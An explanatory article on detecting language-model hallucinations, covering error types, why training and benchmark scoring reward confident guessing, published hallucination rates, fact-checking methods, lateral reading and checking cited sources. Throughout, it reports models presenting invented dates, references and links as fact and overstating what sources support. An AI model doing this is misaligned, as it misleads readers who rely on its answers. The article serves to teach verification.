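# Detecting hallucinations in practice: fact-checking, asking the model about its own confidence, and reviewing its sources

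## What counts as a hallucination, and how to judge a check for one

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a large language model presents as fact. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write answers by predicting one fragment of text after another from statistical patterns in their training data. The answers are often right, but the wrong ones usually read just as well. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview (the generated summary that appears with search results) repeated as true an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers.

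Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% restricted it to confident or plausible errors. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. The distinction matters because a reader who sees "perhaps 1987, but I am not sure" knows the date may be wrong, while a reader who sees only "1987" has no reason to check it.

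The definition includes the word "unsupported" because a statement can be true without any basis. Some tests count these lucky guesses as hallucinations, since a person relying on the answer cannot tell them from knowledge. The definition and the tests apply to individual statements, meaning assertions that can each be true or false on their own. One paragraph from a chatbot may contain a dozen.

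### Four errors that call for different checks

The simplest kind of error is a false statement with no source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The answers had no link to check, so a reader who doubted them would have to find the date elsewhere.

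A fabricated source is a cited work, case or web page that never existed. When the same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles with three different years, and none matched the real 2001 thesis. Searching a library catalogue would reveal all three errors. The newest models seem to make this mistake much less often. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports a late 2026 analysis that found this, though the analysis had not been peer-reviewed.

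An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not support what the model attributes to it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that described SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper, which is real, but that paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Catching this error required reading the paper, not just confirming that it exists.

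An overstated synthesis is a conclusion stronger or broader than the cited sources together warrant. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call it "smoothing". In their example, a deep research agent, which searches many web pages and writes a long report with citations, concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. One cited paper, on a model called Emu3, reports that human evaluators preferred Emu3 to a Stable Diffusion model. But Emu3 scored lower than the Stable Diffusion model on another test in the same paper, and another cited paper limits the conclusion to certain conditions. A reader who checks only whether some source supports the conclusion will find one and miss the overstatement, so the check also has to look for evidence against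 the conclusion.

### Why false statements come out fluent

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. It can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from text about other people because birthdays follow no pattern.

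Their proof turns text generation into a yes-or-no test. Take any plausible sentence, look up the probability that the model gives it, and call the sentence valid if the probability exceeds a threshold. If the model cannot sort valid sentences from errors in this way, it will also generate errors. In symbols:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of sentences that the yes-or-no test misjudges when half are valid and half are errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid sentences divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ is a calibration error that should be small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20%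 of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training ought to correct this by teaching the model to say when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models gets in the way. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring. The researchers propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering beats abstaining on average only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Under the usual scoring, web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search is inconclusive, a guess still scores at least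 as well on average as a blank.

The proof covers models fresh from pretraining, and the scoring argument identifies an incentive but doesn't include an experiment that changes it. Newer test results are at least consistent with the scoring argument. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes questions whose correct answer is "cannot determine", and the best models in its command-line environment, GPT-5.5 and o3, got about a quarter of them wrong. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 system card (a developer's published account of its tests on a model) that Mythos 5.1 abstained on factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

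Style doesn't show whether an answer is accurate. Grammar, tone and the format of a reference follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model reproduces them equally well around a right date and a wrong one. Kim and colleagues observe that nearly every output of a current model is fluent, so fluency "draws no useful boundary" between good answers and bad.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The Turkish news outlet TRT Haber reported in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* that the answers were generally right. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots also got a question about football trophies right on some days and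 wrong on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. Shao suggests that such a tone may itself win trust, but says this hypothesis still needs testing.

### How often current models hallucinate

Published rates run from under 1% to over 90%, mostly because they count different things. HalluHard consists of difficult questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more. The model is instructed to cite a source for every factual claim, and a second model looks the sources up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures recall without web search, originally with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company Artificial Analysis runs it, and the current version is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) gives models a database to analyse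 and counts findings that do not come from the data, even if they are true. Singha Roy and colleagues take the main conclusions of research reports and have one agent collect supporting evidence from the cited documents while another looks for evidence against them. A judge model then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5.

| Test | Web search | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
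| Fan and colleagues, February 2026 | Off | Statements whose source does not exist or does not support them; for programming, whole responses with invented code elements | Claude Opus 4.5: 60.0%; GPT-5.2-thinking: 53.8% |
| Fan and colleagues, February 2026 | On | The same | Claude Opus 4.5: 30.2%; GPT-5.2-thinking: 38.2% |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Off | Wrong answers, out of all questions that the model did not answer correctly | Gemini 4 Argon: 4%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |
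| Singha Roy and colleagues, October 2026 | On | Main conclusions that score 3 or worse for overstatement (range over four question sets) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 25–27%; Claude Opus 5.5: 45–54%; Gemini Deep Research: 85–93% |
| *Hunt Instead of Wait*, February 2026 | Data supplied | Findings that the supplied data do not yield | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 4.1%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.9% |

Only the two HalluHard rows isolate the effect of search, because the models and the scoring stay the same. Search halved the hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. However, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search on legal questions (35.6%, against 33.5% without), and so did Opus 4.5 on programming questions. On research questions, search removed most of the bad references, which fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of statements for Opus 4.5. Content that the source did not support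 also fell, but only to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. A model with search is therefore far more likely to cite a real document than to describe it accurately. Newer versions of both models have since been released, and the questions are hard by design, so 30% is not an estimate of the rate for everyday queries.

The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* needs the most care, because its denominator leaves out every correct answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, as its description implies, then Fable 5.1 gets about 22 wrong, or about 69% of the 32 it doesn't get right. That would make its hallucination rate far worse than Gemini 4 Argon's, even though it answers more questions correctly. In August 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a very small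 model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer almost every question it would get wrong, however little it knows.

A single test run can yield several error rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions in a hard multilingual test wrongly and replied "unsure" to 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, the error rate is 12% of all questions, 27% of the questions it attempted, or, by the Artificial Analysis formula, 18% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

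Counting whole responses instead of individual statements can reverse a ranking of models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented software packages. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. Long answers widen the gap between the two counts. According to AIgazine's second-hand account of OpenAI's tests, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

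### What a checker can use, and two rates for judging a check

A person checking an answer can use independent sources, the sources the answer cites, or the model's report about itself. An independent source is one that the model didn't supply and that isn't derived from its answer. Only an independent source can settle whether a statement is true, and when a false statement cites no source, there is usually little else to check. Reading the cited sources can show whether the citations are accurate, but not whether the sources are right, as in the example of the microscopic bees.

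The easiest evidence to get comes from asking the model how sure it is, or which parts of its answer it doubts. But this report comes from the same system that produced the error, and it is useful only if stated confidence matches actual accuracy (calibration) or is at least higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination). One reason for caution is that Kim and colleagues, who re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, found that the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors, which readers are likely to miss.

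Two numbers describe how well such a check works. The catch rate is the share of false statements it marks as doubtful, and the false alarm rate is the share of true statements it marks as doubtful. The catch rate means little alone, since a check that flags everything catches every error. Measuring either rate requires knowing which statements are false, and labelling them is laborious. Two postgraduates took around ten hours to label about 120 statements for Fan and colleagues, and they agreed on 92.5% of the judgments about content.

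Suppose an answer contains 100 statements, 10 of which are false. A check flags 6 of the 10 false statements and 9 of the 90 true ones, so its catch rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Of its 15 flags, 6 are correct, or 40%. Of the 85 statements it doesn't flag, 4 are false, or about 1 in 21.

If only 2 of the 100 statements are false, the same check catches 1.2 of them on average and raises 9.8 false alarms among the 98 true statements, so only about 11% of its 11 flags are correct. The check is no worse than before, but a reader who follows up several flags without finding an error may well stop looking. With 30 false statements in 100, a level close to the HalluHard result for Opus 4.5 with search, 72% of the flags would be correct and the check would miss 12 errors.

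The share of false statements before any checking is the base rate. Writing b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

and the errors left unflagged, as a share of all statements, come to b(1 − c). The false alarm rate does not appear in the second expression. Lowering it saves the reader work, but only a higher catch rate reduces the number of errors that get past the check.

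## Checking statements against independent sources

A person checking an answer against independent sources first splits the answer into statements, adds the context each one needs to make sense alone, and chooses which to check. For each chosen statement, the checker finds an independent source and records whether it supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

In guidance published in March 2026, the University of Edinburgh tells students to verify facts from a chatbot against reputable sources, but many people go by whether an answer looks right. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students in autumn 2025 how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 usable comments, 46% described some kind of verification, and 70% of those, or about a third of all the comments, involved something outside the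 model, such as a textbook, lecture notes or running the code. More than half described judging the answer by how it looked, for example by noticing that it was illogical or oddly long, which misses errors that look plausible.

### Splitting an answer into statements

The usual method comes from *FActScore* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people. They broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and had freelancers check them against Wikipedia. A model's score was the share of its statements that Wikipedia supported. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Newer models have long since replaced these versions.

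Splitting matters because one sentence can be partly right. Min and colleagues found a mixture of supported and unsupported information in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. PerplexityAI, for example, wrote that the mixed martial artist Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020, which supports the citizenship, contradicts the year, and leaves the day unverified. A careful reader could have caught the wrong year without looking anything up, because the date was still six months away when the researchers published the example.

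It is hard to say how far to go when splitting a text into statements to check. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) take the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one statement for each state but could be split further to include "California exists". They note that earlier studies found no consistent benefit from finer splitting. A person checking by hand can reasonably stop when a single verdict would fit each whole statement.

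Some sentences contain nothing to check. *VERISCORE* (2024), a later scoring method, leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinion. Telling these apart from factual statements takes practice. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people mark which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot contained a factual claim. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round.

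Splitting also removes context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which the host's free-market views clashed with "John Smith's support for government regulations". Reduced to "John Smith supports government regulations", the statement looks complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and mark it false, although the original sentence was right. They ask whether restoring the missing context would change the verdict. If a statement says that a decision by "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure George W. Bush's presidency, "the court" needs no explanation because only one court fits.

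A simpler method comes from *TriQua* (2026), which instructs an automated judge to read the statement alone and look for words that refer to something outside it, such as "other conferences". This works equally well for a person. If the full answer makes clear which conferences are meant, the checker adds their names to the statement. If it doesn't, the checker can only ask the model to be specific and then check the new statement. Automated systems often add context before they split a sentence. For instance, the instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) are to select a checkable sentence, add its context and then divide it. A person who can see the whole answer can add context before or after splitting.

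### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the American College of Pediatricians is. The following answer is invented for illustration:

> The American College of Pediatricians began in 2002. It has about 64,000 members and publishes the journal *Pediatrics*. Its article on bullying advises schools not to build programmes around any one group of students. Its first conference drew 40 doctors. It is a respected voice in child health.

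*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes both this organisation and the similarly named American Academy of Pediatrics, so it can serve as the independent source. The square brackets mark context the checker has restored, a notation Metropolitansky and Larson also use.

| Statement | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The American College of Pediatricians began in 2002 | Supported | It broke away from the Academy that year over adoption by same-sex couples |
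| [The College] has about 64,000 members | Contradicted | Estimates put it at 200 to 500; the Academy has 64,000 |
| [The College] publishes *Pediatrics* | Contradicted | The Academy publishes it; the College has no journal |
| [The College's] article on bullying advises schools not to build programmes around any one group of students | Supported | The paper quotes the passage |
| [The College's] first conference drew 40 doctors | Not found | The paper's description of the College has no attendance figure |
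| [The College] is a respected voice in child health | Not checked | Opinion |

Both false statements attribute a fact about the Academy to the College. The estimate of 500 members dates from 2011, so a careful checker would note the year and look for a newer one, but 500 is so far from 64,000 that a newer figure is unlikely to change the verdict. The errors can also make statements that passed misleading. The College does give that advice on bullying, but a reader who thought the College was the main professional body for American paediatricians would give the advice too much weight.

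### Choosing what to check

*FActScore* and its open-source successor, *OpenFActScore* (2025), count every statement equally, which makes sense for scoring a model. But a reader with only half an hour to check facts needs to rank the statements, mainly by how much harm an error would do. A wrong drug dose is more likely to injure someone than a wrong birth year for the drug's inventor, so the dose comes first, even if models rarely get doses wrong.

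Exact details are also worth checking first, because names, numbers, dates and quotations are easy to get slightly wrong and usually quick to look up. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements, the largest group, of ten, differed from a sentence in Wikipedia by a word or so, often a date or a name. In one, the baseball player Eric Hacker was described as his league's pitcher of the year, when he had been pitcher of the week. By contrast, the claim that an actor "has donated money to various charities" is so vague that an hour of searching might not settle it.

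Some statements depend on others. If a report multiplies a population by a rate and draws three conclusions from the product, checking the population and the rate tests all three conclusions at once. In the worked example, finding out what kind of organisation the College is matters more than counting the doctors at its conference. Min and colleagues also found statements that made sense only if an earlier, unsupported statement was true.

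Their results give some indication of where errors are likely. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three models did worse towards the end of a biography. The researchers suggest that facts such as nationality and profession, which tend to come first, appear more often in training data, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. These gaps may well differ in size for current models, but it is still sensible to look up an obscure detail near the end of a long answer.

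### Lateral reading

The checker also has to judge whether a source is reliable. One way is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page, usually within seconds, to look up the page and the people behind it on other sites. The alternative is vertical reading, which means staying on the page and judging it by its contents and appearance.

Wineburg and McGrew compared the two by watching 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates search the live web while thinking aloud. In one task, participants had up to five minutes each to evaluate an article on bullying from the College's website and another from the Academy's. In a second task, they evaluated an article on minimumwage.com arguing that raising American wages to Danish levels would increase food prices and reduce job opportunities. The site's stated parent is the Employment Policies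 Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute. Participants who hadn't reached the institute's website after five minutes got a hint and up to three more minutes.

| Measure | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for evaluating the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
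| Score for evaluating the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Score for evaluating minimumwage.com, before any hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to do so | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

One fact checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. He read the Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper coverage, and returned after about a minute and twenty seconds. He did not see the significance of the article's advice that schools should single out no group until he returned, when he took it as a reference to gay students and students of colour. Eight of the ten historians also left the article's page, but seven never looked into the organisation behind it. Historians often relied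 instead on the site's logo, its .org address or the article's list of references, which seven mentioned. Of the students, 60% chose the College as the more reliable of the two.

*Stanford scholars observe 'experts'* (Stanford University, 2017) describes a third task, in which participants had to find out who had paid the legal fees in a lawsuit over teacher tenure. The fact checkers again did best, partly because they read through the search results before opening any of them, which the researchers call click restraint. According to Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, they took longer over search results than the other groups did. They saved time by leaving unfamiliar pages early and used some of it to choose where to go next.

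The groups were small and, in Wineburg's words, "the opposite of a random sample". Fact checkers also do this work every day, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the technique from that of their experience. Studies that teach the technique come closer to separating the two. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave 87 college students four one-hour online modules. Average scores rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13, and in a task about a website that disputes climate science, the number who read laterally rose from 3 to 67. However, only 36 of those 67 raised sound doubts about the site. The other 31 still trusted it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

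That study had no comparison group. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 high school students who took six one-hour lessons with 228 who did not, and the taught students improved significantly more. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a larger randomised trial from July 2026, tested 2,666 German adults. Teaching them either to investigate a news outlet or to search for a specific claim improved their judgments only slightly, and some effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

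Searching online can even make people's judgments worse. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. In an experiment with 3,006 people, the searchers were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality pages. Aslett told Newsweek that the cause may be "data voids", topics on which unreliable pages dominate the results. However, *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) found that evidence helped participants, who had to search for it or review it. The paper describes this as a form of lateral reading.

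Together, these studies suggest that the benefit of checking depends on what people find and how they choose among the results. The riskiest way to check is to type a doubtful statement into a search engine and open whatever matches its wording, especially if the subject is obscure. It is safer to think first about who would hold the record, such as a court, a statistics office or a league's archive, and search there.

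A chatbot answer also differs from the websites in these experiments because there may be no page to investigate. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes the SIFT method as a stepwise form of lateral reading. The steps are to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace the claim to its original context. When a statement has no citation, the checker has to find coverage first and then investigate the source.

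### How a check can give the wrong verdict

Circular sourcing occurs when several pages seem to confirm a statement but all got it from the same place. In 2010 the *Washington Post* reported that a Virginia school textbook claimed that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy. Wineburg and McGrew say that no evidence supports the claim. The textbook's author had done her research online, and her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Anyone who checked the textbook against the sites she used would have found the same claim, but not an independent source for it.

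Pages with a common owner cause the same problem. One historian in the experiment searched for minimumwage.com and got a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Identical wording, a shared mistake, or links that all lead back to one page suggest that several pages have a single origin. A checker can correct for this by following the links back and counting origins instead of pages.

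A website can't independently confirm a chatbot's statement if the chatbot took the statement from that site. PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had won the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director. Wikipedia's text contained the same claim, but a table there showed only one award, and the news article cited for the claim did not support it. Wikipedia would normally count as an independent source, but not if the chatbot took the claim from it. Checking the cited article would have exposed the error.

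Pages written by a model are harder to recognise. A search engine may put its own generated summary above the results, and that summary can be wrong in the same way as the answer being checked, as Google's was about the microscopic bees. The University of New England's library guide, *Fact Checking*, advises readers to be wary of anonymous pages and to ask whether a page looks too polished. Polish is a weak clue, and an author or organisation that appears nowhere else is a better sign of trouble. Readers checking a historical fact can use pages from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which are unlikely to be a chatbot's work.

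An old page can confirm a statement that is no longer true. When DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister in September 2026, any news article from that June would have confirmed it. The warning sign is a present-tense statement checked against a page with an old date or no date. Adding a date to the statement before checking it ("Starmer was prime minister on 15 September 2026") shows whether the page is recent enough to settle it.

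A checker can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason when two people share a name. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a checker given the statement "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A page about a building architect called John Miller would seem to support it. A mismatch in profession, place or dates between the source and the rest of the answer is a reason to suspect that the source describes someone else. Searching for the name together with a second detail from the answer usually prevents the mistake.

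The last of these errors is treating "not found" as "false". This error is easy to make with *FActScore*, because its freelancers could mark a relevant statement only as supported or not supported. For example, one of PerplexityAI's statements was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*. A freelancer marked it unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page did not mention the job, although the page on *Românul* did.

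A statement's absence from a source is stronger evidence that it is false when the source is more complete. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are false and the source contains none of those 10. If it covers 95% of the 90 true statements, 4.5 true ones will also be missing on average, so about 69% of the missing statements are false. If it covers only half of the true statements, 45 will be missing, and only 18% of the missing statements are false. An actor's absence from a film's full cast list is therefore good evidence that the actor was not in it, whereas a short biography may leave out films the actor was in.

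Checking every statement in a text, even without error, does not detect omissions. Min and colleagues include a largely accurate biography of Mary I of England written by a model. It says that she was excluded from the line of succession but doesn't explain how she returned to it and became queen.

### Time, cost and accuracy

Human checking in *FActScore* cost about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per statement. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour. If wages made up the whole cost, a biography took 10 to 16 minutes and a statement 14 to 37 seconds. That is close to the best case, since a model had already drafted the division of each biography into statements and the freelancers needed to consult only Wikipedia. The postgraduates who labelled HalluHard's statements for Fan and colleagues needed about five minutes per statement. At that speed, a ChatGPT biography with 35 statements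 would take nearly three hours. Min and colleagues also built an automated checker to avoid the cost of human checking.

When two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 96% of statements for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Agreement overstates accuracy if both people make the same mistake. The researchers re-examined 30 PerplexityAI statements that freelancers had marked unsupported and judged three of the labels to be wrong. They did not re-examine statements marked supported, so the number of false statements the freelancers missed is unknown.

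### When to stop

At five minutes a statement, checking all of a long report could take days. The checker can instead check every statement that would do serious harm if wrong, then number the rest and use a random number generator to pick a sample to check. The results from the sample can then be used to estimate the highest plausible error rate among the unchecked statements.

Suppose the checker draws 30 statements and all of them prove true. If a share e of the statements is false, each draw has a probability of 1 − e of hitting a true one, so the chance that all 30 are true is

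(1 − e)³⁰

With an error rate of 5%, this is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. A clean sample would turn up about one time in five, so it can't rule out a 5% error rate. To find a rate that it can rule out with 95% confidence, set the chance of seeing no error to 5% and solve for e:

(1 − e)³⁰ = 0.05

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If all 30 statements in the sample are correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. At any higher rate, a sample of 30 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of statements checked, so lowering it to 5% takes 59 statements without an error, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. At five minutes per statement, the first takes about 5 hours and the second about 25. If one of the 30 is false, the limit rises to about 15%, and the checker should also look at whatever depends on that statement.

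The calculation assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that the pool is large compared with the sample. If the checker catches only 90% of the false statements, the limit rises from 9.5% to about 10.6%. In a short answer, a clean sample gives a tighter limit because it covers most of the statements. If 30 statements drawn from 40 are all true, then at 95% confidence no more than two of the remaining ten are false.

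The formula also assumes that every statement was equally likely to be selected, which is not the case when the checker picks the ones that are easy to look up. For example, a report might contain 50 statements about well-known facts, all true, and 50 about obscure details, 20 of them false. A checker who takes 30 statements from the well-known half will find no errors, and the formula will give an upper limit of 9.5% when the real error rate is 20%. This is a realistic worry given the gap between ChatGPT's scores for famous and obscure people, because facts about famous people are also the easiest to look up. Statements chosen for their potential harm aren't a random sample either, so finding 30 correct drug doses provides little evidence about the other numbers in the report.

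## Checking the sources a model cites

A citation gives the checker a place to look, but the model picked the source and may have misread it or made it up. Five questions apply to every citation, and their order matters because the later ones take longer to answer and usually make sense only if the answers to the earlier ones are yes.

| Question | How to test it | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|
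| Does the source exist? | Search for the exact title, then compare the authors, year and publisher | Whether it has anything to do with the statement |
| Does the link open? | Click it; if it fails, search for the title or an archived copy | Whether the page is the one the model described |
| Is it on the subject? | Read the title and summary | Whether it contains the particular fact |
| Does it say what the model attributes to it? | Find the passage and compare it with the statement | Whether the passage is true |
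| Is it reliable? | Look up the author and publisher on other sites | Whether other good sources disagree |

Checking only that a cited source exists will miss many errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes how LawDistrict, a legal documents website, sorted 3,609 AI errors in court filings. Invented cases made up 53%, so confirming that every case existed would have caught only about half of the errors. Another 26% misdescribed a real case, and 20% were quotations that do not appear in the judge's opinion. A court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited".

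### Does the source exist?

The usual way to check a scholarly reference is to search for its exact title in a library catalogue or Google Scholar. For a court case, it is to search a legal database for the parties' names and the citation number.

A cited paper may exist even if a search for the reference finds nothing. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, title, year or other details. A second search, for the author's surname and a few distinctive words from the title, will often find the real paper behind a garbled reference. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, give the example of a reference titled "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". No paper has that title, but a real one has a longer title that spells out "intellectual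 disabilities", so the citing authors probably shortened it.

Invented references often contain real parts. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises several early tests that found this. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that invented references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always named a real journal. Hyperlinks were also more common in the invented references (18%) than in the real ones (5%). In another 2023 test, ChatGPT gave five nonexistent papers identification numbers that belonged to unrelated papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. An identifier is therefore evidence that a reference is real only if it leads to a paper with the same title.

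A famous author's name doesn't mean a reference is real. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that real researchers credited with apparently invented titles had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers credited on comparable real references.

Even a work that appears in Google Scholar may not exist. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. It is safer to open the paper itself, or at least its page on the publisher's site.

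### Does the link open?

Rao and colleagues tested this for ten models and deep research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their program requested each link and counted it as dead if the server returned an error or did not respond, leaving out errors that usually mean a site is blocking automated visitors. It then searched for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the page had once existed, so they classed a dead link as hallucinated only if the archive had no copy.

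| Model | Links tested | Dead | Dead, with an archived copy | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

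The share of apparently invented links ranged from 3% to 13% across the ten models. The paper came out in April 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

A dead link alone is weak evidence of invention, because real pages vanish all the time. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that a quarter of the web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were no longer accessible. A missing archive copy is better evidence, but it is still not proof, since the archive never saved many real pages. The size of the resulting error depends on how complete the archive is. Let d be the share of links that are dead, s the share that are dead but archived, and w the share of vanished real pages that the archive saved. Then s/w of the links once led to real pages, and the share of invented links is

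d − s/w

If the archive saved 80% of vanished pages, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research falls from 13.3% to 12.0%. If it saved half, the figure is 8.1%. If it saved about 65%, vanished pages would account for every dead link from OpenAI Deep Research, without any invented ones.

That explanation doesn't work for GPT-4.1. About 18 of its links were dead, and the archive had copies of none of them. If all 18 pages had once been real and the archive had saved half of such pages, the chance of finding no copies would be about 1 in 260,000. The other three OpenAI models with ordinary search showed the same pattern. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written links without taking them from search results, though they could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

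The share of dead links also varies by subject. In a second test, the researchers asked three newer models specialist questions from 32 fields and took the links from the models' search records. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of dead links ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

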